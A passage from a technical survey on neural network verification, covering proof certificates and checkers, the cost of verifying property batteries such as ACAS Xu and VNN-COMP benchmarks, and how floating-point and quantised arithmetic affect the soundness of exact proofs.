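Tracing the lemmas gave most of the benefit and solved the most queries. Across six sets of queries, the global version made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30–88%. Solving took 7–20% longer on five of the sets and slightly less time on the sixth.

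The further step has a drawback for exact checking, because removing lemmas uses up the margin that absorbs rounding errors in the vector. The printed algorithm even allows a removal that brings the largest value to exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction. These tests used only Marabou's floating-point checker, so it is unknown how many of the minimized proofs would pass an exact check.

### Proving the property for a smaller network

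*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts. One proves that a smaller, abstract network satisfies the property. The other proves that the abstract network's possible outputs include every output of the original, so the property holds for the original too.

CORA, a toolbox that merges nodes with similar bounds, produces the abstract network. In one example, three hidden nodes feed an output with weights 1, 1 and −5. The first two nodes are always 0, and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. CORA removes all three and adds this interval to the output node's bias. Marabou can treat the uncertain part of the bias as an extra input between −0.55 and −0.45, so the abstract network needs no new kind of proof.

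A program checks the other part by recomputing the intervals for the removed nodes and confirming that the remaining weights match the original. It can do this in exact arithmetic, without having to decide which nodes to merge. If the abstract network violates the property but the original does not, the verifier has to restore some detail and try again. Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs because the abstract network has fewer nodes, but they present a design without an implementation or measurements. How much shorter the proofs are will depend on how much detail the verifier has to restore.

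### A standard proof format

Marabou writes proofs in its own format, which makes them hard to check with an independent program. PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an existing checker written in Rust, can read them and calculates with unlimited precision. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is mature and much smaller than PICID. Theorem provers such as Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs.

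Alethe uses the form of the Farkas lemma in which bounds need multipliers too, so PICID has to add them. In the toy network's case with both ReLUs active, the vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·a1 − b2 = 0. PICID would take the multiplier for each bound from the coefficient of its variable:

```
(−2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·a1 − b2) + 2·(x1 − 2) + 2·(1 − x2) + 2·a1 + b2  =  −2
```

The first bracket is 0 and every other term is at least 0, so the left side cannot be −2. PICID calculates these multipliers with unlimited precision. If rounding errors in the vector leave a small coefficient on some variable, PICID gives the bound on that variable a multiplier that cancels the coefficient exactly. A vector computed in floating point can therefore pass even though Alethe requires all variables to cancel, provided the remaining constant is still negative.

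The SAT solver CaDiCaL supplies the part of the proof that combines the cases. If Marabou finds that one of its own vectors fails, PICID marks the step as a "hole", and the proof is incomplete until a more reliable solver fills it.

More than 99% of the proofs that PICID generated passed the check. PICID also gave one unsound verdict, which without a proof would have looked like any other UNSAT verdict. The proof showed which steps may have caused the error.

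NeuralSAT also produces proofs in its own format and has its own checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Its proofs are compact but omit many details, so the checker must do more work. Isac and colleagues could generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one of their query sets because of technical limitations.

### Bound propagation and TorchLean

Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN derive bounds on the output instead of contradictions, but the certificates are similar. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, a checker verifies that a list of multipliers proves an upper bound by confirming that no multiplier is negative, that the combined inequality has exactly the claimed coefficients, and that its right side is no larger than the claimed bound. The paper also allows a certificate to merge the results of two branches. For example, if one branch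 proves y ≤ 3 and the other proves y ≤ 5, then y ≤ 5 holds for their parent node.

Hidden nodes are difficult to check because the upper line for an undecided ReLU depends on the bounds of its input. Those bounds also need certificates, and so do the earlier layers' bounds from which the verifier derived them. A checker can either verify all these certificates or recompute the bounds using the lines the verifier chose.

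George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *TORCHLEAN*. Their framework, TorchLean, lets users define neural networks in Lean 4, a programming language and theorem prover. A certificate in the style of alpha-beta-CROWN contains the bounds for each node, the slopes α of the lower lines and, if needed, the ReLU states that the verifier fixed. The Lean checker repeats each step and accepts the certificate only if its bounds match those in the certificate.

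George and colleagues tested the framework on 30 robustness queries for networks that classify handwritten digits. The Lean program established robustness for none of them with interval arithmetic and for six with CROWN bounds, whether or not it optimised the slopes. An external program with optimised slopes reported 13 as safe, but no checker had confirmed its results. George and colleagues treat such results as untrusted until Lean has replayed the certificates.

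The six successes described as "Lean-verified" are not exact proofs. The program calculated the bounds in ordinary floating point for speed, and Lean's logic contains no definition of those numbers, so Lean cannot prove anything about their rounding errors. The proof also does not cover the correctness of the Python script that converted the network and property files.

TorchLean offers more rigorous arithmetic, including real numbers for proofs, intervals with proven rounding, and a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating point. The floating-point model can be extremely slow. It took about 1,212 seconds to run one step of a search for violations in a neural controller, roughly 80,000 times as long as PyTorch, which took about 0.015 seconds. TorchLean's developers were still working on a full Lean version of alpha-beta-CROWN's search. The verifiers that handle the largest networks currently have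 the least support for exact checking.

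## What it costs to verify a battery of properties

A battery of properties is a set of queries to be verified together. The ten ACAS Xu properties form one battery, and a robustness study of an image classifier may need a query for each of thousands of images. The total cost is a sum over the queries:

```
total time = sum over all queries of
                 number of splits × time per split
               + time to record the proof
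               + time to check the proof
```

The time per split is the time the solver spends on linear problems after fixing a ReLU. Exact arithmetic multiplies this time, by ten or more if Katz and colleagues are right. The number of splits can double with each additional ReLU that the bounds leave undecided, and the proof grows with the number of splits. In the worst case, a tenfold slowdown in arithmetic increases the total time about as much as three or four more undecided ReLUs would.

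The ReluSplitter queries in VNN-COMP 2026 exploit this doubling. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers of these queries rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but bounds settle fewer of its ReLUs. The property stays the same, but the designers give verifiers three times as long for the rewritten networks.

### Reluplex's ten days on ACAS Xu

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the times and numbers of splits for their ten properties. The figures are outdated as a measure of speed, but they show how much each factor contributed. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

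| Property | Networks and verdict | Total time | Splits | Time per network | Time per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 s | 1,522,384 | 9,622 s | 0.26 s |
| 2 | 1 UNSAT | 463 s | 88,388 | 463 s | 0.005 s |
| 2 | 35 SAT | 82,419 s | 284,515 | 2,355 s | 0.29 s |
| 3 | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 s | 52,080 | 670 s | 0.54 s |
| 4 | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 s | 23,940 | 297 s | 0.52 s |
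| 5 | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 s | 58,914 | 19,355 s | 0.33 s |
| 6 | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 s | 548,496 | 180,288 s | 0.33 s |
| 7 | 1 timeout | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | 1 SAT | 40,102 s | 116,697 | 40,102 s | 0.34 s |
| 9 | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 s | 227,002 | 99,634 s | 0.44 s |
| 10 | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 s | 88,520 | 19,944 s | 0.23 s |

The completed runs took about 877,000 seconds, or ten days, not counting the five timeouts. Property 1 accounts for 45% of this time, at about 2.7 hours per network. Properties 3 and 4 make up 84 of the 166 completed runs but less than 5% of the time. Property 6, on a single network, took more than four times as long as those 84 runs together.

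Nearly all of this variation comes from the number of splits. Apart from one odd result for property 2, the time per split stayed between 0.23 and 0.54 seconds. The number of splits per network ranged from 570 for property 4 to 548,496 for property 6. If exact arithmetic had made every split ten times slower, the same search would have taken about 100 days.

In the robustness tests of Katz and colleagues, each input may change by up to δ, and verification time grows with the size of the input region. Times are in seconds, and the verdict is UNSAT unless otherwise noted.

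| δ | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 609 | 57 | 53 | 656 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 24 (SAT) | 285 | 99 | 1,168 (SAT) | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 239 (SAT) | 1,167 | 436 | 977 (SAT) | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 135 (SAT) | 5,880 | 863 | 2 (SAT) | 14,560 |

A larger box loosens the bounds and leaves more ReLUs undecided. For the three points that were robust at every δ tested, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the time by a factor of roughly 900 to 2,400. Doubling δ from 0.05 to 0.1 increased it by a factor of 9 to 21, so on these queries a tenfold slowdown from exact arithmetic would slow verification about as much as doubling the width of the box. The SAT times follow no such pattern, because the solver stops at the first violation it finds. At point 4 it took two seconds for the largest box and almost 20 minutes for a box half as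 wide.

### Current competition times

VNN-COMP 2026 gave each tool 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. Three tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186, with 139 UNSAT and 47 SAT verdicts. All three ran on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and an Nvidia A10G graphics card.

PyRAT's times for the whole battery add up to about five minutes, roughly 1/3,000 of the time Reluplex needed for a slightly smaller one. Better algorithms and better hardware both contributed, but the figures do not show how much each did. Ladner and colleagues number the problems instead of naming the properties, but the verdicts fit the order of properties 1 to 10. If the problems follow that order, PyRAT proved property 1 in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network, and property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, in 10 seconds.

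These times exclude start-up, which now takes longer than verification. PyRAT needs 7.5 seconds to start, so 186 separate runs take 23 minutes to start and five minutes to verify. Ladner and colleagues mention a batch mode as an idea for future competitions. The times also exclude tool tuning. Kaulen and colleagues report that participants in the 2025 competition chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final tests.

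Results on other sets of queries are more mixed:

| Set of queries | Parameters per network | Time limit | Problems | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 178 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 18 |

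The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, probably because some of the properties allow only a few pixels to change and so leave few ReLUs undecided. Across the whole regular track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%.

Verifying a large battery of properties still takes a lot of computing time, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 sets, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and those alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

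The competition does not require exact proofs for any of these results. Ladner and colleagues call UNSAT proofs "a longer term goal". For properties 1 to 4 of the ACAS Xu battery, the competition's tools found 135 UNSAT problems. In tests by Isac and colleagues, proof-producing versions of Marabou returned UNSAT for at most 113, even though the 2025 tests allowed five hours per query. The checker for those proofs used floating-point rather than exact arithmetic.

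Missing proofs matter more as a battery grows. If one UNSAT verdict in 1,000 were wrong, independently of the others, a battery of 139 would have a 13% chance of containing at least one false verdict. Comparing tools does not always reveal such errors. In 2026 the tool ACT reported UNSAT for all 200 queries about vision transformers, while no other tool solved more than 123. The designers of that set had filtered out most queries with known counterexamples, so a false UNSAT could easily go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets. Its 200 verdicts may be right, but nobody can check them without proofs.

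### Cheap attempts, parallel runs and smaller regions

A counterexample ends a query at once, so most tools look for one before splitting. A SAT answer also needs no proof tree. On ACAS Xu, alpha-beta-CROWN gave each of its SAT answers in about half a second or less, whereas Reluplex had averaged 39 minutes on the 35 networks that violated property 2.

SuperSimple, which its developer deliberately kept basic, shows how many problems simple methods can solve with little computation. It searches for a counterexample with gradient steps, then tries bound propagation without splitting. On a machine without a graphics card, it solved 1,551 problems in the regular track, or 46%. These included 1,007 SAT answers, compared with 1,182 for alpha-beta-CROWN. It was fast but unreliable, receiving 14 penalties, all on the SAT ReLU benchmark.

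Separate queries can run on separate machines, which shortens the wait but not the total computing time. The wait still can't be shorter than the longest query. Reluplex's battery would have taken at least 50 hours even with a machine for each run, because of property 6.

A verifier can shorten a long query by dividing its input region and verifying the parts in parallel. As with case splits, the answer is UNSAT only if every part is UNSAT. Dividing the region too evenly can waste work. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu box with δ = 0.1 gives 32 boxes the size of the one with δ = 0.05. For point 5, if each took 1,331 seconds like the central box, the total would be about 42,600 seconds, compared with 14,560 for the undivided box. With 32 machines, the wait would fall to 22 minutes. A verifier can avoid much of the extra work by dividing only the parts it fails to solve.

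### Reusing work between queries

The queries in a battery often overlap, but verifiers usually start each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the conflicts that Marabou finds, which are combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out. A SAT solver applies these conflicts to later queries on the same network, just as learned clauses shorten the search within a single query.

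This reuse is sound only if the later query refines the earlier one, so that its input region and its set of forbidden outputs both lie within those of the earlier query. A combination that is impossible under looser constraints is also impossible under tighter ones, but the reverse is not always true. In the absolute-value network, for example, ReLU(−x) cannot be active when x lies between 0.5 and 1. A verifier can reuse this fact for x between 0.7 and 0.8. If it reused the fact for x between −1 and 1, it would miss every counterexample with a negative x.

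Bisection for the largest safe distance lets a verifier reuse conflicts from some earlier queries. If it tests δ = 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075, the third query can reuse conflicts from the first but not from the second. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with a precision of 0.001. Reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185.

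The gain was larger when the verifier divided input regions, since each part is a narrower version of the original query and can inherit its conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 680 queries from the training of a network that certifies the safety of a spacecraft docking controller. The verifier solved 189 of them without dividing the region. On the other 491, it allowed five seconds for the first attempt, then halved the widest input range and increased the time limit by half after each timeout. Inheriting conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. The verifier divided regions both with and without inheritance, so this gain comes from the reuse alone.

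In a third test, the verifier searched for a small set of pixels that determines the classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and for those images the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Recording the conflicts sometimes slowed the search slightly during roughly the first 20 seconds.

Two different properties of a network rarely refine each other, so this rule gives little help across the ten ACAS Xu properties. It does not cover the four queries for one ranking property either, because they have the same input region but different forbidden outputs. However, bounds on the hidden nodes that follow from the input region alone are valid for all four queries and could in principle be reused, as could any conflict whose Farkas vector shows that its proof does not use the output constraints.

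Related queries with different input regions can also share proof work. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports speedups from this sharing, for example on properties about image patches and geometric changes, but finds that the possible speedup is limited in each setting.

Reusing conflicts makes exact checking more important, since one conflict caused by a rounding error could make several later verdicts wrong. The proof for a later query must therefore include the proof of every conflict it reuses. The old Farkas vectors remain valid in the later query, as they do after a case split.

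### Exact arithmetic only for the proof

The search can use floating point if a checker then confirms each leaf in exact arithmetic. Reluplex did not produce proofs, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how long this checking would take. Its UNSAT runs took 8.7 days and made about 2.6 million splits, which would produce about as many leaves. Checking each leaf takes around 14,000 multiplications. At an assumed rate of ten million exact multiplications per second for short fractions, checking them all would take about an hour. Even if lemmas increased the number of vectors twentyfold, the check would take less than a day, compared with about 87 days for the search if exact arithmetic made it ten times slower throughout.

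The exact checker in Imandra, which takes longer than Marabou's search, is still far from this speed.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* similarly proposes reducing the work of the search itself. The verifier would first use fast linear relaxations and treat ReLUs exactly only in cases that the relaxations do not resolve. It could also share a learned inequality between cases, provided that the inequality holds over the whole input domain and has a rational certificate. The paper gives no measurements for this design, so it is unknown how much work it would save.

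### What a finished battery supports

If every query in a battery is UNSAT, the networks satisfy all the properties, each within its own input region. A timeout leaves its property undecided, however many others the verifier has proved. Reluplex timed out on five queries, four for property 1 and one for property 7. If we read the order of the 2026 verdicts as above, property 1 holds on those four networks, but property 7 is false, and alpha-beta-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds.

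The choice of networks also matters. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4 on 42 of the 45 networks. In the 2026 results, three networks violate each property, so these must be the three that the 2017 tests left out.

A battery's proofs also apply only to inputs inside its regions. Property 1, for example, covers only intruders flying at up to 60 feet per second. A SAT verdict does not always mean that a network is unsafe. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice for a distant, slow intruder. The 35 violations of it turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour the previous advisory, even if it was a turn.

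When a battery samples many inputs, timeouts turn its result into a range. Kaulen's set includes two networks for small colour photographs, one wider than the other. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04% of the test images on the narrower network and timed out on 6.58%, so the true share lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. On the wider network it proved 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust despite having fewer proofs.

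## What an exact proof says about a network that runs in floating point

An UNSAT verdict whose certificate passes an exact check proves a property of a function on the real numbers, but not of the deployed program, which rounds after almost every operation.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) distinguishes a network from its interpretations. The same weights define one function over the real numbers, another in 32-bit floating point and a third in 8-bit integers. A property can hold under one interpretation and fail under another, so a verification problem is incomplete unless it specifies the interpretation.

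### The order of additions

Specifying 32-bit floating point does not determine a single function, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, which the ONNX file does not specify. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines a reduction order as a sequence of steps, each of which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. There are three ways to pair up three numbers, about 34 million ways to pair up ten, and more than 10⁷⁶ ways to pair up the 50 products at a node in the later layers of an ACAS Xu network.

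Software libraries order their operations to suit the hardware. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the processor instructions or the convolution algorithm changed a network's outputs, sometimes on the same platform. In other experiments it cites, language models' answers changed with the number and type of graphics cards and with the number of inputs processed at once. Parallel scheduling can also make one machine give different results for the same input. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that gave three different outputs in 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware but was deterministic on Nvidia hardware.

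Most such differences do not affect the decision. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's scores differed between all three systems tested, but its predicted next token changed on only one. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that a numerical difference in an image classifier is harmless as long as the leading class is well ahead.

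### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output the network would have in full precision, even if the verifier computes in floating point. A practically sound verifier bounds the output of the deployed program, whose order of operations may vary from run to run. The paper proves that interval arithmetic and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness.

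The toy machine with four binary digits shows why. Suppose a node adds 16, 1 and −16. A verifier that computes (16 − 16) + 1 with outward rounding gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum. A program that computes (16 + 1) − 16 outputs 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have gotten [0, 2], which contains both values. A difference in precision has the same effect. With 2²⁴ in place of 16, a double-precision verifier gets exactly 1 in every order, but a single-precision program can get 0.

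The paper's adversarial networks exploit such differences. One part of each network computes a value that depends on the precision or the order of operations, and so indicates where the network is running. The rest of the network uses this value as a switch, so that the network behaves well under the arithmetic the verifier assumes and badly in the deployment environment. All the verifiers tested in the paper, several of them well known, were vulnerable.

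A bright pixel triggered the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid in a digit classifier. The wrong answers it caused also occurred in exact arithmetic, so an exact solver would have found them. But a backdoor triggered by the deployment environment may cause no wrong answers in exact arithmetic. An exact solver would then return UNSAT with a correct proof.

One defence is to make the deployed computation always give the same output for the same input. *CertiSum* (2026), which deals with training, describes two ways to do this for sums. The first is to add the terms in the same order on every run, which makes the results repeatable. The second is to add all the terms without rounding, in a sufficiently wide register, and round once at the end, which gives the same bits for every order and every correct implementation. According to *TAO* (2025), however, systems that remove such variation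 are slower and take more engineering effort. *TAO* instead proposes accepting any result within a tolerance that accounts for rounding.

### Proving the property with a margin

A tolerance can also make a real-number proof apply to the running network. Suppose that, for every input in the region, the computed output differs from the exact one by at most E. To show that a computed score always stays below 1,500, the verifier proves that the exact score always stays below 1,500 − E. If the property compares two scores, each may be off by E, so the exact scores must differ by more than 2E. Only a constant in the query changes, so the query is still in LRA, and solvers, Farkas vectors and checkers work as before.

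To find E, we start with a single weighted sum. Leaving aside overflow and extremely small results, each rounding step multiplies the exact result of an operation by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u. For rounding to nearest with p binary digits, u is 2⁻ᵖ. With two products, the computation looks like this:

```
exact:      w1·x1 + w2·x2
computed:  (w1·x1·(1 + δ1) + w2·x2·(1 + δ2)) · (1 + δ3)
```

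In a sum of n products, each product picks up one such factor from its own multiplication and one from every addition it passes through. Whatever the order, it passes through at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n factors. Multiplied together, n factors differ from 1 by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which textbooks call γₙ. The error of the whole sum therefore satisfies:

```
|computed − exact|  ≤  γn · (|w1·x1| + … + |wn·xn|)
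γn  =  (1 + u)^n − 1,  or about n·u if n·u is small
```

The bound covers all 10⁷⁶ orders at once, so nobody has to know which one the library uses.

For example, suppose the weights are 16, 1 and −16 and all three inputs are 1. The exact sum of the products is 1, and the sum of their absolute values is 33.

| Format | Binary digits | γ₃ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy machine | 4 | 0.199 | 6.6 |
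| 16-bit | 11 | 0.0015 | 0.048 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 53 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The largest error that actually occurs on the toy machine is 1, so the bound is pessimistic. But it can't be a small fraction of the result, because the terms 16 and −16 cancel in the result while the rounding error remains. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022) shows that even very small ReLU networks can have a relative error of 1, meaning the error is as large as the correct output.

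### How the bound grows with depth

A ReLU adds no rounding error and never increases the difference between two values. Each layer therefore passes on the errors it receives, multiplied by its weights, and adds its own rounding errors.

The network with h = ReLU(x + 16) and y = h − 16 has two such steps. Let x lie between 0.5 and 1. On the toy machine, the first addition has an exact result of at most 17, so its error is at most 17/16, or about 1.06. The computed h is then at most 18.06, and the subtraction adds an error of at most 2.06/16, or about 0.13. This gives E = 1.19. An exact proof that y is at least 0.5 then guarantees only that the machine's output is at least −0.69, which is consistent with its output of 0 for x = 1. In single precision, the same calculation gives E ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the exact proof guarantees an output of at least 0.49999.

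Murray gives a general rule for the error D that leaves each layer:

```
D(layer) = α · D(previous layer) + β,    with D = 0 at the input
```

α is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two lists of values, with a small correction for rounding. β is the layer's rounding error, which grows with the size of the values that enter the layer. If α and β were the same in every layer, the error bound after six layers would be 6β for α = 1 and 63β for α = 2. The bound can thus grow exponentially with depth, although it stays small if the layers stretch differences only slightly.

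The rule applies only if no number overflows, so Murray's method also checks for overflow, one layer at a time. Both the check and the error bound must hold for every input in the region. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) instead tracks a separate relative error for each node. This analysis is finer, but it covers only one given input rather than a whole region.

### What the margin costs a robustness certifier

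Murray used these bounds in a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin between two scores, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. So when the margin at x exceeds L·ε, no input within ε of x can reverse the order of the two scores. The check is very fast, but L usually overstates the network's sensitivity. This makes the check conservative, though perhaps not enough to absorb the rounding errors in the running network.

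It does not always do so, as Murray's counterexamples to the formally verified exact certifier of Tobler and colleagues show. To find them, Murray moved test images across a decision boundary, then searched back along the line towards each original image, and collected 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers in each number format. The distances ε at which the certificates were false depended on the precision:

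| Format of the running network | Distances of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These distances are far below the range of 0.141 to 0.3 at which people normally test these classifiers. At the normal distances, Murray ran the networks in 32-bit arithmetic to search for counterexamples to the certificates of ordinary test images, and found none.

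The result changed when Murray added a bias of one million to every node in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This leaves the exact function almost unchanged but magnifies the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic about a million times. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the normal distance that the running network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

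Murray's own certifier subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin:

```
computed margin at x  −  L·ε  −  (error bound at x + error bound within ε of x)  >  0
```

The formula needs two error bounds because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to the exact function. One bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and the other bounds that difference at the nearby input. L bounds how much the exact margin changes between the two inputs. The running network has no Lipschitz constant because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close.

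The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the certifier certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle physics data set, and the others contain images.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
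| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision before deployment. It measures how large the hidden values are and how much the 32-bit values differ from the double-precision ones, then uses these measurements in place of some worst-case estimates.

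The CIFAR-10 network lost 27 percentage points because its inputs are large relative to the distance ε. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost just over one point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, while L·ε depends on ε. The overall size of the input is 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST, so rounding takes up much more of the available margin on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly, which accounts for rounding at every product, lost even more. Its share of CIFAR-10 images both certified and correctly classified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray had left out part of GPUPoly's allowance for rounding. The share for Murray's certifier, with measurements, fell from 35.95% to 27.52%.

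In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates when it accounted for rounding error. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's certifier could not certify anything. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which makes γₙ about 3.5 in that format. The error bound for one node in the first layer is therefore more than three times the sum of the absolute values of its weight-input products. The certifier also certified nothing at the normal distances for the three altered networks, so it issued none of the false certificates.

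Murray proved the theory in the Rocq theorem prover, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds every operation separately according to the usual standard. It does not yet cover fused operations or specialised accelerators, which are among the features that make deployed networks vary.

### Verifying the program bit by bit

A verifier can reproduce each rounding error instead of bounding it. It then analyses the program itself, with a specific number format and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of a program that lacks a property of the function it computes. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers. But a program that computes it in 32-bit arithmetic returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input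 x = 15.00000286, because it rounds the denominator up.

The paper's 912 test problems, all written in C, range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answer for each problem comes from how the problem was built, from trying every 32-bit input, or from other verifiers' results. Each of the eight software verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per problem.

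| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC solved the most, but 28% of the violations it reported did not exist. The missing function definitions mentioned earlier probably caused most of these false reports.

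Size was a bigger obstacle. The average success rate was 42% for single layers with 2 to 10 values, but below 10% for every category of whole networks. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong answers, solved 16 of 108 problems about one family of networks, and ten of those 16 involved layers only four nodes wide. ESBMC has not improved steadily since. The 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 problems but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

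### Networks that compute with integers

Quantised networks use only a few bits per number to save time and energy. In the version that Henzinger and colleagues study, a node adds up integer products and a bias, divides the sum by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to a fixed range. If the sum is 17 and the divisor is 4, the output is 4. Unlike in floating point, the order of the additions does not matter as long as no intermediate sum overflows. But the rounding steps are much larger than in 32-bit floating point, so a proof about the real-valued network gives little information about the quantised one.

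The graph of such a node is a staircase instead of a ReLU's two straight lines. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of bits, so the linear programming methods that work well for real-valued networks become extremely slow. Henzinger and colleagues translated the network into formulas about individual bits for an SMT solver. They made this approach up to a thousand times faster by fixing values they could determine in advance, using only the bits each variable needs, and removing redundant parts of the formulas.

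Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, use mixed-integer constraints instead. For example, division by 4 with rounding down can be written as 4q ≤ s ≤ 4q + 3, where s is the integer sum and q is a whole number. Such an encoding describes exactly what the machine computes, so if an exact mixed-integer solver refuted the query, its proof would apply to the running network without an error margin.

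### Whether rounding makes the problem harder

Verification over the real numbers is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

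The proof translates formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks that use very long numbers. For example, in the formula "for all x there exists a y such that x and y differ", both variables are 0 or 1. One part of the network outputs the constant 01, which lists the two possible values of x. Another part reads two bits for y from the network's input, one for each value of x. The bits 10 differ from 01 in every position, so the formula is true. With k "for all" variables, the numbers need 2ᵏ bits, and one bitwise comparison covers all 2ᵏ cases. The problem description stays short because it gives only the number of bits, and 2ᵏ takes k + 1 digits to write in binary.

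Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that many readers have misunderstood this result as showing that quantisation itself makes verification harder. They separate the cases:

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the machine's number format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
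| Number of bits given separately; fixed-point numbers, or floating point with a fixed exponent length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits given separately; general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

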